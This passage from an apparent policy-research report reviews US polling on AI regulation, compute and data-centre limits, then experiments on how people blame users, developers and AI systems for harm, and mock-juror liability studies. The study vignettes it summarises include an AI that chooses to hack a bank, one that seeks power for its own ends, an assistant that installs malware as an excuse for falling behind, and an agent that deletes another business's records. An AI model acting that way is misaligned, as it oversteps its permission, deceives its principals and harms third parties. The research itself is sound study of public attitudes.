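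A fairer comparison would use a one-sided statement about companies. In a January survey of 5,008 people, reported in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 69% agreed and 17% disagreed that decisions about AI "should not be left alone to a small group of private tech companies". Agreement was at least 13 points lower than for the control statements, even though the one-sided format encourages agreement just as much. This is some evidence that control is the more popular theme, but a different firm asked the question five months earlier, and "left alone" is an awkward phrase. I would want to see both kinds of statement in the same survey before relying on the difference.

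Human control of AI also drew broad support in a poll with better sampling. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on September 24–28, 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

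People rated each goal separately, so they could agree with all of them. But the lower scores for innovation and China show that they didn't call every goal important. Still, human control scored no higher than jobs, and a worker can lose her job to software that does what her employer wants, without any machine going rogue.

### Safety standards and the cost of delay

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The university ran the poll with its schools of computing and business. Because the question included a drawback, this 86% looks more impressive than the same figure for the off switch.

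But many people wouldn't see slower development as a drawback. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac's warning about delay may have given most of the public another reason to say yes. The AI Policy Institute's objections also included government control over companies, which more people might mind.

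The word "independent" may have helped as well. Quinnipiac didn't say who would write the standards, whereas the institute mostly named the government in its questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job of handling AI. "Independent" may therefore be a safer word for advocates than "federal", although nobody seems to have tested the two against each other.

Support for safety standards for the most powerful AI models is also broad, but it is less strong than support for some other AI protections. In *Proceed with Caution*, a poll by the centre-left think tank Third Way, 84% of voters supported these standards and 58% supported them strongly. Almost as many (83%) supported standards for chatbots that children use, but 70% supported them strongly, and 74% strongly supported protecting victims of scams and deepfakes. Even if a ceiling effect prevents a message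 from adding many supporters, the message might still make existing supporters care more.

Views about AI can change a lot without changing support for rules. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in 2026, a much smaller gap than the reversal in confidence might suggest.

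### Slowing down or stopping

Whether a poll finds that most Americans want to stop the development of powerful AI depends heavily on whether it also offers a milder option. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, even though most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This fear evidently doesn't lead most people to demand a halt.

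In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. The ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved that they would be safe. It was chosen by 63% of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Most of the 63% seem to have wanted some restriction and chosen the ban because it was the only one offered.

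People also like a compromise. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes an earlier poll in which voters chose from four approaches, ranging from pausing AI altogether to letting companies develop it freely. Eighty percent chose mandatory safety measures, which in this poll included having a government board certify each new model before its release. That is quite a strict policy, but it may have seemed moderate because a pause was also an option.

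These results make it easier to interpret the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute is a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme risks, and it published this survey of 2,000 adults itself. It reports the following:

- 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
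- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever.
- 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

The 5% is hard to dispute, since other polls have also found very few people who want to go faster. The 64% for a pause is less certain. It is twice Quinnipiac's figure for stopping and three times the AI Policy Institute's figure for a ban when guardrails were also an option. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey read short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before answering, which may have alarmed them. The proposals also differ in their details, so the gaps between the polls don't measure the effect of wording alone.

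The Future of Life Institute also asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. The highest-rated ones concerned human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power. The result fits both frames, so people can want a pause because they fear the machine, its owners, or both.

Many people may want AI to slow down so that they can keep their jobs, whether or not they think companies are greedy or machines could go rogue. In a March poll of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that more people wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it, and that those who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want restrictions. In another poll by CBS News (2026) in May, 65% of adults expected fewer jobs.

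### Training runs and chip exports

Compute controls include at least three policies that affect different people, so support for one is poor evidence of support for another. A cap on training runs would limit how much computation developers can use to train a model. Export controls keep advanced chips away from certain countries. Limits on data centres stop companies from building the facilities where the chips run.

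No published study appears to have tested how either the corporate-greed frame or the autonomous-failure frame affects support for limits on training compute. Ordinary polls also provide little evidence about support for such limits. The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire has no question about a computing threshold. Its temporary ban concerns how powerful a system is, and a voter could support limiting a system's power but reject a compute cap as the way to do it. Bullock and colleagues came closer by asking about a ban on very large data centres, but only as one part of their score for bans.

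The finding that 86% of respondents want an off switch doesn't fill the gap. The AI Policy Institute explains in its report that an off switch could involve controlling access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model that is already in use, or cutting the power to a data centre. Respondents didn't see that explanation, and most of them probably imagined a button.

The evidence on exports is better. The institute asked about restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". Supporters argued that the restrictions would stop adversaries from using American technology against the US, while critics said they would hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries. About 64% supported the restrictions and 16% opposed them. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats (72% to 61%).

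The only threat in the question is a foreign enemy, which puts it in the malicious-misuse part of the human-misconduct frame. It gives no reason to think that blaming greedy companies would increase support, and it describes chip sellers as companies the policy might hurt. It also combines chips with software, so it's unclear how many of the 64% would support controls on chips alone.

Fear of adversaries may motivate people more than a wish to beat them in a race. When the institute asked about priorities, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. But in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Voters surveyed by Third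 Way ranked competition with China last among their concerns. Export controls could therefore win less support if they are presented as a way to beat China than as a way to keep dangerous tools from adversaries.

### Data centres

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points to 61%, while support fell from 21% to 14%.

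Over the same months, people's views on regulating AI and their expectations of its effects on the country hardly changed. If worry about AI itself had driven the rise, those answers should have changed too, so something that affected people more directly must have caused most of it.

The most likely reasons for opposition to data centres are bills and local resources. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a March Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. The reasons they cited included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

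Blue Rose Research looked at these reasons in more detail for America Is All In, a climate coalition. In its March 2026 report, 52% of respondents opposed building AI data centres close to where people live, and another 8% supported building them near other people's homes but not their own. The firm then showed people random pairs of concerns and asked which was worse. They picked higher utility bills in 64% of the pairs that included that concern, pressure on local governments to give up land in 60%, power cuts in 59%, and air pollution from fossil fuels in 51%.

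Some of these complaints are about corporate greed. The idea that data centres benefit large technology companies more than the community won 53% of its match-ups, and the idea that the public may end up subsidising them won 56%. But these complaints concern land, taxes and electricity, so a company could satisfy the critics by paying for its own power and still train a dangerous model at the site.

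The 11 concerns on Blue Rose's published list don't include AI safety. This doesn't prove that people don't care about it, because respondents can't choose a concern they aren't shown. The list may also be incomplete. Every concern on it won more than half of its match-ups, which would be impossible if the 11 had competed only with each other, so the firm may have tested others that did worse.

Support for a nearby data centre depended heavily on its source of electricity. If wind or solar power supplied most of its energy, 53% would support it and 28% would oppose it. With coal or gas, 31% would support it and 47% would oppose it. A limit on computing power that relies on local opposition to data centres could therefore lose its support once a developer builds a solar farm.

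The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) uses the institute's own survey to argue for a different conclusion, that opposition depends less on the data centres than on whether they come with rules. When respondents chose between keeping data centres out of their community and accepting one with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose to keep them out. When the data centre came with guardrails, 38% chose to keep them out and 47% accepted it.

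Those guardrails went well beyond safety and could include transparency rules and help for workers who lose their jobs, so the 19-point fall can't be attributed to fear of dangerous AI. The unregulated option also oddly required anyone who accepted a local data centre to agree that AI producers should face no additional regulation. The press release describes "majority support" for the regulated data centre, but 47% is not a majority. The institute's figure of more than 70% comes from a question that made respondents choose between a regulated and an unregulated data centre, with no option to refuse both.

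A climate coalition's pollster found that clean energy wins people over, and an AI policy group found that AI guardrails do. Both findings could be right, because people may welcome almost any concession from a developer they distrust. Neither survey tested cheaper electricity, AI guardrails and clean power against each other, so the results don't show which matters most.

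## Experiments on who gets blamed when AI causes harm

Critics of the word "rogue" worry that any blame people place on a machine reduces the blame they place on the company behind it. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea in vignette experiments, where people blame the user far less when an AI acts on its own. There is much less evidence that this also reduces blame for the company that built the AI, although a set of experiments on discrimination gives the critics some support.

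### When the AI chooses the method

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026), Carro and Lagnado report five experiments with about 690 people in the UK and US. Each participant read a version of a story in which a powerful, widely used AI system is involved in hacking hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen what happened.

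In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user, Henry Brown, who asks the AI to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or crime, and the AI decides by itself that hacking is the best method. Participants rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and rated Brown 42 and 45. When they explained their ratings, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and rule-breaking (18%).

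The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 160 people split between three versions:

- Brown orders the AI to break into the bank's accounts. Participants judged him more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62) and blamed him far more (87 against 47).
- Brown asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. The AI was now more of a cause (80 against 51) and got more of the blame (74 against 50).
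- Brown merely tells the AI that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI starts seeking power for itself, decides that it needs money, and hacks the bank. The ratings hardly changed, at 78 against 48 for causing the losses and 73 against 49 for blame.

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the crime. Part of that drop reflects Brown's much better behavior, not just the system being called autonomous. He made a vague request instead of ordering a robbery, which deserves less blame no matter who carries out the crime.

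More surprisingly, giving the AI its own goal made no difference. Participants blamed an AI that sought money to gain influence no more than one that took a terrible shortcut on an assigned task, even though the first is close to the AI in the main expert argument for autonomous danger. Each version had only about 50 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. If the result holds, advocates who want people to see the machine as responsible don't need to describe an AI with its own goals. It would be enough to describe an agent that picks a harmful way to do an ordinary job, which is roughly what the PocketOS agent did.

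The ratings for the obedient AI also bear on Andrew Ferguson's argument about tools that follow orders. Participants mostly agreed with him, since they put more of the blame on the man who gave the order. In an earlier experiment that Carro and Lagnado cite, where one human ordered another to do something harmful, people generally saw the person who carried out the order as the cause. Participants seem to have treated the AI as less free to refuse than a human, but they still gave it a blame rating of 47 out of 100, which is high for a tool.

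### The same act by a person, a company or a machine

In Carro and Lagnado's third experiment, the AI and Brown swapped roles. When the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he did, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When the AI told him only to make money and hacking was his own idea, they rated his blame at 94 and the AI's at 26.

People were quite willing to blame the AI, but they blamed the human at least 20 points more for the same decision. Brown's blame rating was 94 for choosing to hack the bank and 50 for making the vague request, compared with 74 and 26 for the AI.

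One of the role-swapped stories, in which the system orders Brown to commit the crime, calls it a "rogue AI". Brown's blame rating was 87, the same as when he gave the order himself. This is weak evidence that calling an AI "rogue" doesn't excuse the people involved, because there was no matching story without the word, and Brown was a bank robber, whom few readers would excuse however the story was worded.

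An older experiment, reported in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), also included a company. The researchers analysed answers from 513 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the story, "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot able to make its own decisions. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the pollution made anyone ill.

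Stuart and Kneer expected people to blame the human most, the firm less, and the robot least, but the firm and the human received nearly the same blame in every version. People blamed all three more for polluting knowingly, and this knowledge affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a firm, or a robot. The similar blame for the firm and the human is mildly encouraging for the corporate-greed frame, since it suggests that a company is as easy to blame as a person. But Jarvis Ltd. was an unfamiliar farm contractor, and readers may have feelings about OpenAI or Google that they don't have about such a company.

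When people fell ill, the robot got less blame than the human or the firm. Oddly, it also got less blame than it did when heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. The researchers favour an explanation based on what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where an autonomous machine does harm and nobody can properly be blamed for it. They suggest that when real harm occurs, people become reluctant to blame the robot because they want to find the human who is really responsible.

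If that is right, serious AI accidents would turn attention towards companies without campaigners' help. The experiment can't confirm this because participants rated only the robot, Jarvis, not the farming company that had put it in charge of its fields. The evidence that harm lowered the robot's blame is also thin. The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

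### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment is the most useful for comparing the two frames because it adds the company that made the AI. About 160 people each read one of two stories.

In one, Brown orders the hacking. The developer's own security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway, "prioritizing speed to market and the desire to outpace competitors". This combines the corporate-greed frame with malicious misuse.

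In the other scenario, which is a version of the mixed account, Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack. The developer had done too little security testing, and experts thought more testing could have caught the problem. Brown had also left the AI unsupervised while grocery shopping.

The table sets the blame ratings beside those from the second experiment, where the stories did not mention a developer.

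| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses to hack, developer did too little testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories, even though it was furthest from the crime. When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the developer significantly more than the AI. They also rated the developer's role in causing the losses higher, at 82 compared with 73 for the AI, though that smaller gap could be due to chance.

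Most of the developer's 82 points of blame added to the total rather than coming from the user or the AI. The user and the AI together had 124 points before the developer appeared and 105 afterwards, so at most 19 of the developer's points could have come from them. In the story where the user ordered the crime, nobody else's blame fell at all. People can evidently blame a machine for doing something terrible and also blame its maker for not stopping it.

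Of the 19 points, 13 came from the user and 5 from the AI. Carro and Lagnado report that only the user's fall was statistically significant. The data don't fully support their conclusion that a new human in the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The user's fall only just reached significance, and they found no significant difference between the developer's effect on the user and its effect on the AI. With samples of this size, the AI's true fall could easily have been anywhere from nothing to about 15 points. The comparison also relies on groups recruited for separate experiments, and the group who read about the developer was almost nine years older on average.

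Even if blaming the developer lowered the machine's blame by 15 points, most of the developer's blame would be new rather than shifted from the machine. It is safer to conclude that blaming the developer takes little blame off the machine than that it takes none.

Critics worry about the opposite effect, that blaming the machine will reduce blame for its maker. The developer scored 78 when the AI obeyed an order and 82 when the AI acted by itself, so the AI's independence did not protect the company. But the stories also differ in other ways. The developer in the first story knew about the danger, which makes its conduct worse, while the malicious user may have drawn some blame away from it. This experiment cannot show how those differences balance out.

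The biggest gap is that neither of Carro and Lagnado's stories has a careful developer. Both companies did something wrong and got worse ratings for it. The critics are presumably most worried about cases where the company says it did everything right and the machine behaved unexpectedly. A fair experiment would need a developer that ran all the recommended tests and still released a system that went wrong.

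The greedy developer also got no more blame than the one that failed to test properly. This is weak evidence because much else differed between the two cases, but it gives campaigners a reason to question whether accusing companies of greed adds anything. Accusing them of carelessness may be enough, and carelessness is easier to prove.

Participants did distinguish between the two companies on one question. They rated the developer 81 for foreseeing the harm when its tests had revealed the danger, but 62 when it hadn't tested properly. This could matter for liability, since negligence claims often depend on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. A firm that avoids looking for problems might be as unpopular as one that finds them but have a better legal defence, which is an argument for making tests compulsory.

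### When blame does move

Carro and Lagnado's last experiment shows that blame can shift between people and machines after all. They told the same story about Brown but described the AI as two components: a language model that works out the steps and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done exactly the same thing as before. The model got 70 and the tool got 79. (When Brown ordered the crime, the extra detail made no significant difference to anyone's blame.)

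That 22-point fall is larger than the one that followed when a new company was added to the story. It doesn't fit well with the idea that only humans draw blame away from other humans. More likely, people spread blame across all the parties they are told about, and those who did the least wrong lose the most blame. On this view, Brown lost blame because his request was innocent, and a developer that skipped its safety tests would lose less.

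But nobody has tested this with a developer. A company's report on an incident often contains a lot of technical detail about models, tools and permissions. If such detail can halve the blame on a user, it might also reduce blame on the company, even if nobody uses the word "rogue".

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments for *Blaming Humans and Machines*, with 1,153 participants in total, also recruited through Prolific. In the first, an AI system rejects a woman's application for a software job. In the others, a hospital's AI decides that an emergency patient is not a critical case, and in some versions the patient dies. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user (the employer or the hospital) deserved.

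Participants in every experiment put a lot of blame on both the developer and the user. They blamed developers more when the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, and hospitals more when the patient died. Blame for the AI itself changed much less, even when the reason it gave for rejecting someone was that she was a woman.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed. Some participants read that it had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, and others read nothing about how it worked. A campaign switching from one frame to the other would do something very similar. The added description had almost no effect on how autonomous people thought the system was, and no significant effect on whom they blamed. One sentence about machine learning is evidently not enough to change what readers think computers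 are. The AI in Carro and Lagnado's study, by contrast, visibly did something nobody had asked for, so a campaign would probably do better to describe what a system did than to call it autonomous.

Lima and colleagues then grouped people's explanations for how much they had blamed the AI. On a seven-point scale, people who pointed to the machine's own role blamed the AI 1.8 points more than people who didn't, and blamed the developer 0.3 points more. The researchers conclude that blaming the machine did not shift blame away from the developer.

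People who stressed that the AI had been programmed blamed the AI 1.0 points less and the developer 0.5 points more. This gives critics of the word "rogue" a little support, because persuading people that AI only follows its programming might lead them to blame developers somewhat more. However, the researchers did not assign these views, which people already held. The result for the AI is also partly circular, because people who write that software can't be blamed will naturally give it a low blame score.

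Together, the two patterns suggest that advocates risk less than critics fear when they stress the machine's behaviour. Doing so probably won't make people forgive the company, and advocates can still explain who built the machine and what its builders failed to do.

### Weaker outrage at discrimination

The best evidence for the critics comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), which reports eight studies. Most are about a technology company that hires almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm, depending on the version, gives women's applications lower ratings.

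In the main test, with 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a human was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The difference appeared again in five further experiments covering race, age and gender, though it was only 0.26 standard deviations in the largest, a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The researchers argue that people get angry about prejudice and doubt that an algorithm has any. When they controlled for how prejudiced people thought the screener was, the difference disappeared.

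What this does for the company is less clear, and the studies that asked about it gave three different answers:

- In one, people reported their outrage at the company twice, before and after they learned about the discrimination. They started out angrier at the company that used an algorithm (24 against 11), because they disliked the practice itself. After the news, outrage was 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the company with the human, and the gap was no longer significant. The algorithm gave the company no protection overall.
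- In another, each participant judged two discriminating companies side by side. They thought slightly less badly of the one that used an algorithm (54 against 60).
- In the last, 225 men judged a lawsuit by rejected women. Their agreement that the company was liable averaged 67 when a human had screened the applications and 49 when an algorithm had.

The 18-point drop in liability is large, but the lawsuit was for intentional discrimination, and participants read that the women had to show "intentional prejudice". People who think an algorithm is less prejudiced than a person will almost automatically find less intent. The researchers had also asked participants how prejudiced the screener was just before they read about the lawsuit, which may have strengthened the link between their judgments of prejudice and liability.

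Negligence and strict liability claims do not require proof of intent. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants gave a careless developer a blame rating of 82 out of 100 when its AI acted entirely on its own. So blaming the algorithm may help a company answer an accusation of bad motives but do little against an accusation of carelessness. No experiment has compared the two accusations directly. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for the corporate-greed frame, which accuses companies of bad motives.

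Information about the developer can raise or lower people's outrage at an algorithm. In another study by Bigman and colleagues, with 783 people in the US and Canada, outrage on a seven-point scale was 5.9 for a human screener and 5.5 for an algorithm of unknown origin. It rose to 5.8, about the same as for the human screener, when the algorithm came from a firm known as a hostile place for women to work. It fell to 5.0 when the firm was run by women and known for treating them well.

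A few sentences about the people behind the machine were enough to close the gap, which helps advocates who can document what a company did. It also means that a good reputation protects a company. An AI company known for caring about safety might face less anger than its rivals when its system causes the same harm, although sexism and unsafe engineering are different enough that this needs testing.

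When Bigman and colleagues instead made the algorithm seem human, by describing it as forming its own tastes and opinions, people saw it as more prejudiced (60 versus 46) but were no more outraged (52 in both cases). They suggest that a humanlike machine also seems easier to forgive. Other researchers have tested how humanlike language affects support for regulation.

### How well the older findings have lasted

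Bigman and colleagues presented an early version of their work in 2019, and Stuart and Kneer's paper appeared in 2021. Their participants judged an imaginary robot and a hiring program before ChatGPT existed. Lima and colleagues published their results only five months after its release. People who now use chatbots every day may have quite different ideas about what an AI can intend.

Some of the older results were uncertain even at the time. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people and found the opposite of the earlier work. Participants saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. They suggest that the explanation for the weaker outrage depends on details of the story that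 nobody has identified.

Comparisons between humans and machines have also been inconsistent in other areas. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors reassign fault when they can no longer blame AI, describes two experiments on driving. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human made mistakes. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

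*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments in which about 1,400 people read about an office assistant that deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. People judged a chatbot more harshly than a human when the assistant had no name, but judged an AI less harshly than a human when the assistant had a name and was simply called an AI or a human. The name and slightly different label apparently reversed the result, so general claims that people blame machines more or less than humans should be treated with caution.

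Manoli and colleagues also found that the named AI's misconduct made people think worse of AIs in general, whereas the named human's misconduct did not have the same effect on their view of humans. For a campaign, this may matter more than who gets the larger share of blame. A story about one badly behaved agent could make people warier of every company's AI, while one about a greedy company might only make them switch to a competitor. The experiments did not include companies, so they did not test the second possibility.

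Older studies mostly compared a machine with the human it had replaced, such as a hiring algorithm with a recruiter. Carro and Lagnado instead put the machine and the company that made it in the same story and let people blame each as much as they liked. This is the most valuable change in the research, because campaigners need to know how much people blame each.

### From blame to policy

All of these studies use invented incidents, and most participants were people who take online surveys for small payments. Carro and Lagnado paid each person less than a pound and used the same bank robbery scenario five times. Their participants also knew for certain what the AI, the user and the developer had done, whereas after a real incident the company would dispute the facts and hire people to help.

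People in these experiments rated the developer and its AI on separate scales, so they could give 82 points to the developer and 68 to the AI. The law may not allow this. If a legal process made people divide a fixed amount of fault, any share given to the machine would reduce someone else's share.

Most importantly, none of the experiments measured support for regulation, compute controls or lab oversight. Blame doesn't necessarily predict that support. A person can blame a developer but oppose new laws, perhaps because existing courts seem good enough, or think a developer blameless but want strict rules because its product is so hard to control.

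In all three experiments, Lima and colleagues asked how responsible each party was for making sure that the decision was correct, which is the nearest thing to a policy question. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings were 4.1 to 4.4 for developers, 4.0 to 4.9 for users, and 2.7 to 3.3 for the AI. Even people who were willing to blame a machine mostly expected humans to make sure its decisions were correct, much as Li and colleagues' participants expected companies and governments to deal with the harms of chatbots.

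People blamed developers more when a patient died or a decision was openly discriminatory, but these details had little or no effect on how much responsibility people gave developers for getting decisions right. If support for lab oversight follows this sense of responsibility more closely than it follows blame, framing could change whom people blame without changing their views on oversight.

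## Mock jurors and liability for AI harm

Unlike the participants in those experiments, many American civil juries have to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, and the shares determine who pays. An AI system can't be one of those parties because it isn't a legal person and has no money. If jurors think a machine was 15% at fault, they have to assign that 15% to somebody else, and if they assign it to the injured person, nobody pays for it.

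Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what people do with the machine's share in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment with 199 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant acted as a juror in two of four invented lawsuits. In every case, a victim loses $100,000 and sues both a person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice to make fake kidnapping recordings, and a scammer uses one to get money out of her husband.
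- A man with a kidney condition harms his kidneys after a friend gives him an AI-written diet plan and adds his own advice to fast.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the author loses his book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

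### Blaming a machine that cannot pay

Before judging the cases, participants learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An action counted as fault if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm probably would not have happened without the action, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Participants then divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.

About 36% of the mock jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case, and they did so in 97 of 389 individual judgments, or about a quarter. This is less than Carro and Lagnado's experiments might suggest, where people readily blamed an AI that chose to hack a bank. The different stories may partly explain the gap, but the legal definition may also have made jurors less willing to blame the AI, since it is odd to ask whether software took reasonable care.

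Participants blamed the AI most often in the two cases where the company had helped cause the harm. They assigned it some fault in 40% of judgments about the leaked novel and 37% about the deleted records, compared with 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

One participant put 65% of the fault on the agent that deleted the records and none on the company, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics of the word "rogue" fear this kind of reasoning. Another participant put 35% on the agent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. People who thought AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the machine, and the slight association could easily be due to chance.

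### Where the machine's share goes

Participants next learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the 100% again among the victim, the company and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They found leakage in 73% or 27% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how they measured it.

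Three participants who judged the leaked novel show why the figures are so far apart. All three started with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI.

| Participant | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | Counts towards the 73% | Counts towards the 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

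The higher figure is based on the assumption that a company should take on all of its machine's fault, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does at work. Participant A assigned fault this way. Participant B spread the 15% across everyone in proportion to the fault they already had, which is leakage under the higher figure but not under the lower one. Participant C gave the author and the editor more than their proportional shares and cut the company's share from 40% to 30%.

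The 73% figure is useful to someone who already believes that companies should answer for everything their AI does. But the participants had not been told to apply that rule, and Participant B was no more lenient toward the company, relative to the others, than before. The 27% figure is a better measure of whether blaming a machine helps its maker. Most judgments did not blame the AI, so leakage affected 18% of all judgments on the broad measure and 7% on the narrow one.

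In the kidnapping and diet cases, the company arguably did nothing to cause the harm, so participants had good reason not to give it the machine's share. But those cases supplied only about 25 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI. Even if the machine's share leaked in all 25, it must also have leaked in at least 46 of the other 72 (64%) on the broad measure.

A more serious problem is that every participant saw the AI on the list of culprits, while real verdict forms don't list it. Without a comparison group that never saw the AI listed, the experiment can't show whether thinking of the machine as a culprit reduces the fault assigned to the company.

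### What a few points of fault are worth

How much leakage costs a victim depends on the rules where the case is heard. Two of them deal with a victim who is partly at fault:

- Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the compensation. A victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000.
- Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing, so that 1% costs the whole $100,000.

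Two other rules deal with defendants who share the fault. Suppose the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant is also 1% at fault, and a poor defendant is 98% at fault:

- Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for their own share. The rich defendant owes $1,000, and the victim may never see the rest.
- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount owed from any defendant who is at fault. The rich defendant may have to pay all $99,000.

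The next table applies these rules to the three verdicts on the leaked novel, assuming that the editor has no money.

| Participant | Comparative negligence with proportionate liability | Comparative negligence with joint and several liability | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $55,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| B | $47,000 | $88,000 | $0 |
| C | $30,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

Under proportionate liability, the author would get $25,000 less from Participant C's verdict than from Participant A's. Joint and several liability reduces the difference to $15,000, because the company has to cover the penniless editor's share. The remaining difference comes from the additional fault that Participant C assigned to the author. Under contributory negligence, the author would get nothing from any of the three verdicts, because all three participants found him partly at fault.

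Many US states use a compromise in which victims recover nothing if their share of the fault reaches a threshold, either 50% or 51% depending on the state. Under the 50% rule, a victim with $100,000 in damages recovers $51,000 if 49% at fault and nothing if 50% at fault. The man who followed the diet plan and ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor would have recovered nothing under either rule, because participants assigned him 64% of the fault on average.

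### When jurors can see the money

In the last phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and an on-screen calculator updated the amounts as they typed. A random third learned about comparative negligence and proportionate liability. The others learned about one of those rules and, in place of the other, a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence. The researchers wanted to know whether people would change their findings of fault to get the victim paid.

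Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 that crossed the same thresholds in the comparison group. Participants who learned about a threshold rule were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end up on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6 points. None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect on its own.

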